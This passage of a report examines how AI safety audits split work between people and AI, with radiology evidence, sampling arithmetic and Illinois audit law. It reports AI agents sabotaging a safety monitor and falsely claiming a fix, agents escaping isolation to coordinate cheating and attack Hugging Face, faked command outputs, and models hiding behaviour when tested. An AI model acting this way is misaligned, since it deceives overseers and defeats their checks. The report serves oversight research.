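Petri had found evidence against the other two, and its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. This evidence was lost when Petri combined the results. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.06, which a harmless model with a few more minor faults could also get. The harmless models in this test did have more minor faults than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released. Comparing average scores with that version's would have been enough to expose all three saboteurs.

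This result supports reading an agent's top-scoring transcripts more than it supports people's judgement in general. The only auditor tested also co-wrote the paper and probably knows this kind of audit as well as anyone. Nobody tested a person without Petri. That would hardly have been practical, since reading 2,100 transcripts in two hours would allow less than four seconds for each.

The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide. In Transcript 1 of the post, for example, a model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. A model that sabotaged work more subtly, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, might never produce a high-scoring transcript for a person to read.

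### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to learn how ExploitGym scored their work.

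Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe examining the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all.

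They therefore left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They rated each example from 1 to 5, then studied and wrote reports on the highest-rated examples and some random ones. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project.

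The researchers read many of the messages themselves, but only selected passages of the transcripts. An agent picked most of these passages, OpenAI staff suggested some, and others were chosen at random. The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

| Question | What the AI did | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Were the transcripts complete? | Traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more |
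| When did each action happen? | Estimated times from clues in the transcripts | The median error was 12 seconds on 139,000 known times, and OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions |
| Did agents fake their records? | Found faked command outputs in 96 transcripts | The researchers found cases it had missed |
| Did any agent try to alert a person? | Found ten possible examples of agents considering it | Only three to six were real, and none of those agents followed through |

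OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether the set was complete, the researchers traced a random sample of messages, and could find who wrote only 3 of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that its first set contained about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. An audit team can use this check on any set of records, because it doesn't require knowing what the missing ones contain.

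Checking the AI's conclusions was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and short excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without context. The researchers say they had to defer substantially to the AI. Even the figure of 700 attackers comes from one of its searches. An early search for deception missed the faked command outputs, which turned up only after further analysis and a search specifically for tampering.

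Wijk and colleagues describe several other errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. When one of them submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem.

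GPT-5.6 Sol was not independent of the attack either, since about 5% of the attack's agents ran on it. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they also say they could not have done the investigation in six days without it.

They could not rule out that some agents had faked their records more skilfully, because all the faking they found consisted of small, obvious tests. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, and they don't know why so many agents stopped at about the same time on July 12.

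The agreement with OpenAI excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

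## Dividing the work of a safety audit

METR's researchers had agents do most of the reading because nobody could have read all the records in six days. A team that plans its audit in advance has more choice about how to divide the work between people and AI. The evidence favours having AI generate tests and sort records, while people read what it flags and a random sample of what it doesn't. Much of that evidence comes from medicine, so it supports this division as a starting point more than as a settled procedure. The evidence is least useful when the audited system hides its behaviour.

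### Four arrangements

In July 2025, the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same task on the same scan. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes their three alternatives. The table adds a fourth arrangement, independent readings, and shows how each of the four would work in an audit.

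| Arrangement | In radiology | In a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI prepares the patient's history, then a radiologist reads the scan | AI gathers the relevant logs, then an auditor judges the transcript |
| Person first | A radiologist reads the scan, then AI drafts the report | An auditor decides what went wrong, then AI drafts the finding |
| Separate caseloads | AI handles some scans, radiologists others, and both handle the rest | AI passes some transcripts alone and auditors read others |
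| Independent readings | Both read the scan, and someone resolves disagreements | Both judge the transcript before seeing the other's verdict |

Rajpurkar and Topol favour dividing the work mainly because radiologists who see an AI's answer sometimes ignore it when it is right and accept it when it is wrong. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that they favour separate caseloads, which include letting AI rule out normal scans and using risk scores to decide how many people read each case, as the MASAI trial did. They think AI must get much better at handling context before hospitals can widely use the AI-first arrangement. That arrangement also makes an auditor dependent on the information the AI gathers.

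Other radiologists draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. In Orenstein (2025), *Getting Along With AI*, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that studies in which AI alone outperforms experts using AI show that clinicians need training. Coaching did reduce the number of ignored alerts in the Kenyan clinics, but the fact-checkers remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every claim. Nina Kottler wants people and AI to work closely together because her practice, Radiology Partners, found that each catches disease the other misses. This shows that they make different errors, but not that radiologists can tell whose answer to take when the two disagree.

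Many radiologists also object to AI deciding cases alone. In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study, 15 of 18 radiologists stressed human oversight and wanted to keep the final decision. *Radiologist burnout* warns that giving up control could expose radiologists to liability for cancers the AI misses. These objections concern responsibility more than accuracy, and an auditor who signs a report on transcripts nobody read could similarly be held responsible for problems the AI missed.

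Rajpurkar says the evidence comes from narrow tools, and AI able to detect many conditions at once might work better alongside people. He co-founded a company that develops such AI, as Radiology Business notes in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. The framework is a proposal, and he and Topol call for pilot programmes to test it.

Evidence from breast screening gives some support to having a person and an AI read each case independently. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology (2026)* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms in which a second radiologist read only the cases where the AI disagreed with the first. This cut second readings by up to 87% while maintaining screening performance. But a person still has to read every case once, which an audit team with millions of words of transcripts may be unable to do.

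### Why calibrated judges are not enough

A team that collects two verdicts needs a rule for disagreements, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident judge. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove that such rules can be less accurate than either judge alone, even if both judges are perfectly calibrated.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Any such rule can do worse than the least accurate judge unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

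Suppose an auditor and an AI each rate 100 transcripts, giving each one either a 40% or an 80% chance of a problem. The table shows two invented batches that would receive the same ratings.

| Auditor's rating | AI's rating | Transcripts | Problems in batch A | Problems in batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 18 | 12 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 38 | 32 |

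Both judges are calibrated in both batches. For example, the auditor gives 50 transcripts a 40% chance of containing a problem, and 20 of them do. But the same rule can succeed on one batch and fail on the other.

| Rule | Correct in batch A | Correct in batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the auditor, or always follow the AI | 70 | 70 |
| Flag if the average rating is above 50% | 64 | 76 |
| Flag only if both ratings are above 50% | 76 | 64 |

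In batch A, most disagreements arise because something harmless alarmed one judge. In batch B, each judge notices real problems that the other underrates. The team can't tell from the ratings which batch it has. Here, following the more confident judge gives the same results as averaging, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

In their proof, Peng and colleagues construct an unfavourable batch of cases for any rule that sometimes overrules each judge. For each judge, they take a pair of ratings where the rule overrules that judge and build a set of cases where doing so is a mistake. On that set, the rule does worse than the overruled judge and no better than the other. Mixing the two sets produces a batch on which the rule does worse than both judges.

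The one exception is a calibrated judge who is completely certain. Such a judge is always right, so deferring is safe. Being 95% certain isn't enough, because the judge may be right far less often than that when the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors, as automated line calls do in tennis. In an audit, a log that proves an agent deleted a protected file could justify overruling anyone's opinion.

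The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combinations usually fail. It also counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether other ways of scoring errors would allow a guarantee. Teams can avoid the problem if the judges' errors are independent, which nobody can ensure for a person and an AI, or if the teams have data on how both judges assessed the same cases. The measurement of *V*(*x*) in the fact-checking experiment provided such data. In the example, finding the right answer for a few of the 20 disagreements would probably be enough to tell the two batches apart, since 4 of the disagreements are real problems in batch A and 16 are in batch B.

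### Asking people only the most useful questions

A team can also divide a single case, asking a person about some aspects and leaving the rest to AI. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. AI rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A selection rule then determined which human ratings to add, and a statistical model combined these with the AI ratings to predict the reviewers' average score.

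A human rating is worth its cost if it says something the AI's ratings don't and if that affects the final score. In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking about one aspect is:

*value = (weight in the final score)² × variance that the AI's ratings leave unexplained*

Suppose novelty has a weight of 2 and an unexplained variance of 1, while writing has a weight of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 4. The rule gives novelty a value of 4 and writing a value of 1, so people should be asked about novelty, even though the AI is worse at predicting their views on the writing. This explains why asking about the aspects where people and AI disagree most did worse in the test.

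When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly for the final score, its average error was 1.91 points. A statistical model that used only its ten ratings reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human rating reduced it to below 0.55. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting GPT-5-mini's ratings to past scores, before any person rated an aspect. With the two GPT models tested, two or three human ratings were usually enough to match a prediction from all the human ratings. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took four or five.

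Simple rules worked best. Using the same questions for every paper worked better than choosing different questions for each one, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more complicated rule.

The results probably overstate how much work the method saves. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract single ratings from finished reviews instead of asking reviewers for them, and the same reviewers had also given the scores that the method was predicting. A reviewer who has to judge only a paper's novelty may still need to read most of it. In an audit, the AI could list the files an agent changed, and the auditor could decide whether the user had authorised those changes. That saves time only if the auditor can decide without reading the whole transcript.

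### One audit in numbers

Suppose an audit team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a violation, and enough time to read 1,000. Reading 1,000 at random would turn up about 10 violations. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the transcripts with a violation and 495 of the 9,900 without one. The team reads all 585 flagged transcripts, then a random sample of 415 from the 9,415 unflagged ones.

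The AI has missed 10 violations. Each has a 4.4% chance of being in the sample (415 ÷ 9,415), so the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

*1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 36%*

For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 2,400 unflagged transcripts.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the AI missed nothing. Even if the readers make no mistakes, 415 clean transcripts are compatible with up to about 66 missed violations at the 95% confidence level. If the AI had missed 66 and caught 90, its sensitivity would be only 58%.

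The base rate changes what the flags and the sample are worth.

| Violations in 10,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Readings left for the sample | Violations missed by the AI | Chance the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 2% | 491 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 415 | 10 | 36% |
| 500 | 925 | 49% | 75 | 50 | 34% |

In Orenstein's article, Kottler makes the same point about scans, saying that doctors should trust an AI's all-clears more and its warnings less when disease is rare. With 100 violations among the transcripts, only about one unflagged transcript in 940 contains a violation. But that rate doesn't account for severity, and a violation the AI missed could be the most serious one.

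So far, we have assumed that the readers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they would catch 80 of the 100 violations if they read everything. The number of violations they confirm among the flags and find in the sample then depends on whether they miss the same ones as the AI.

| Overlap in what people and AI miss | Violations confirmed among the flags | Chance the sample reveals a missed violation |
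|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 36% |
| Independent errors | 72 | 30% |
| People miss everything the AI misses | 80 | 0% |

The arrangement in the bottom row has the most confirmed violations, but its sample would appear free of violations no matter how many times the team repeated it. A team that counts only confirmed violations would prefer this arrangement, even though it has the larger blind spot.

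Readers may also defer to the AI. The next table assumes that errors are independent and that readers who check transcripts properly still flag 5% of the sound ones by mistake.

| AI verdicts that readers accept without checking | Violations confirmed among the flags | False alarms confirmed among the flags | Chance the sample reveals a missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 25 | 30% |
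| Half | 81 | 260 | 16% |
| All | 90 | 495 | 0% |

When readers defer to the AI, the audit looks more productive, but there is no longer a reason to have readers. The team could reduce deference by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the flags until the reader has given a verdict. About 9% of the transcripts in the mixed pile would contain violations, compared with 1% of all transcripts, and this higher rate might also keep readers more alert. But readers would lose the AI's help in finding the relevant passage, which matters when a transcript is as long as a book.

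### Who should do which task

The evidence differs greatly in strength between an audit's tasks.

| Task | Who should do it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | People, who then look at AI suggestions | Weak |
| Generating probes | AI, under a person's direction | Moderate |
| Sorting records | AI, with people reading the flags and a random sample | Strong in breast screening, weak in AI audits |
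| Judging severity | People, before they see the AI's rating | Moderate that AI ratings influence people, weak that this order prevents it |
| Checking the AI auditor | People, using cases with known answers | Weak |
| Signing the conclusion | A named person | No experiments |

**Choosing what to test.** AI suggestions widened the students' range of attacks on the shopping assistant, but some students felt anchored by them. GPT-5-mini's subtasks also missed the deception they were supposed to help detect. Both results are reasons for people to choose the questions before they consult AI, although nobody has compared this order with the reverse.

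AI's advantage in volume matters most in **generating probes**. The best evidence is that AuditBench's helper model and automated attacks on the security puzzles succeeded. Neither result shows how much a person's direction adds.

**Sorting records.** MASAI is the best evidence for any task in the table, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, and an audit team can't read all of 10,000 transcripts. The closest result from an AI audit, the saboteur test with Petri, involved only one expert and five models. GPT-5-mini's confidence did not help identify its mistakes about deception, so a team shouldn't assume that a low score means a transcript is safe.

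**Judging severity.** Both the students and the mammogram readers often adopted the AI's ratings. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's rating is a sensible precaution, but it made little difference in Pesapane's experiment. The evidence for showing people relevant quotations without a verdict is slightly better, and comes from the raters who checked Gemini's sentences.

A team can test an AI auditor by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it finds 90 of 100, it probably catches between 83% and 94% of violations of that kind. METR's researchers found that dates and missing records are easier to check than interpretation. A second AI can help with these checks if people also verify some of its answers.

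The reason to have a person sign a safety audit's conclusion is that someone must answer for the result and explain how the team reached it. No experiment shows that a signature makes a conclusion more accurate. A signature is of little use if the signatory can't say which conclusions people checked and which came from AI alone.

### When the audited system hides its behaviour

The calculations above assume that violations appear in the records. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test transcripts contain no violations for people or AI to find, however carefully they read. The team then needs other evidence, such as records of ordinary use, the model's training data or its internal activity. Additional training can also help, as it did in the sandbagging game, though more as a remedy than as a way to identify the sandbaggers.

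A different problem arises when an AI auditor shares the audited model's flaws, because the violations are in the records but the AI doesn't flag them. Suppose the AI in the worked example can't recognise half of the 100 violations. It flags 45 of the other 50 and the same 5% of sound transcripts, which leaves 460 readings for the random sample. The AI has now missed 55 violations, and the chance that the sample contains at least one of them rises to 94%. A random sample will therefore probably expose a blind spot this large, although it can easily miss a few scattered violations.

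This works only if people can recognise violations that the AI misses. If they would recognise only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to 74%. If the audited model has written records that look harmless to people too, the chance falls to zero. So a team that suspects concealment should read fewer flagged transcripts and more randomly sampled ones, and should give the sampled ones to people who have not seen the AI's scores or summaries.

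Running the same AI twice adds little protection. A second AI with 90% sensitivity would cut the 10 misses in the original example to one if its errors were independent, but would leave all 10 if it missed the same things. Using a different developer's model should reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data may still share some flaws. Neither the shopping study nor METR's investigation used an auditing model from a different developer.

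Concealment also makes the data a team needs to combine judgements safely less reliable, because those data come from older models. If a new model misleads the AI in a new way, the team may be applying the rule that worked for batch A to a case like batch B. Planted violations have the same limitation, because the people who write them can include only the tricks they have thought of.

### What the law requires of auditors

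Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

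Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, describe the methods used and the information the auditor reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature.

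While the bill was being debated, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that it would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that later amendments clarified who could do the work. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. This concern is fair, because trained raters often disagree about medical errors and AI transcripts.

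The audit section doesn't mention auditors' use of AI. An auditor could apparently have AI read every record, as long as the report described the method and a person signed it. The section doesn't require auditors to report the AI's error rate or which findings a person checked. It also doesn't specify whether an auditor may use the developer's own model, or whether free computing credits like those METR received would count as a financial interest. The developer may forbid auditors to copy or remove materials, which could in practice leave them with the developer's AI tools or none.

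The required audit is also narrower than the ones in this section's examples. It checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework and meets related duties, such as publishing transparency reports, so an auditor might meet the requirement without testing a model or reading any transcripts. But the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which gives auditors a reason to ask how the developer looks for concealment.

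Outsiders may learn little about how an audit divided the work. The developer must publish the report but can redact trade secrets and security information. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

Other American states require less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Under their laws, developers need only describe how they use third parties to assess risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee auditing organisations, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar system.
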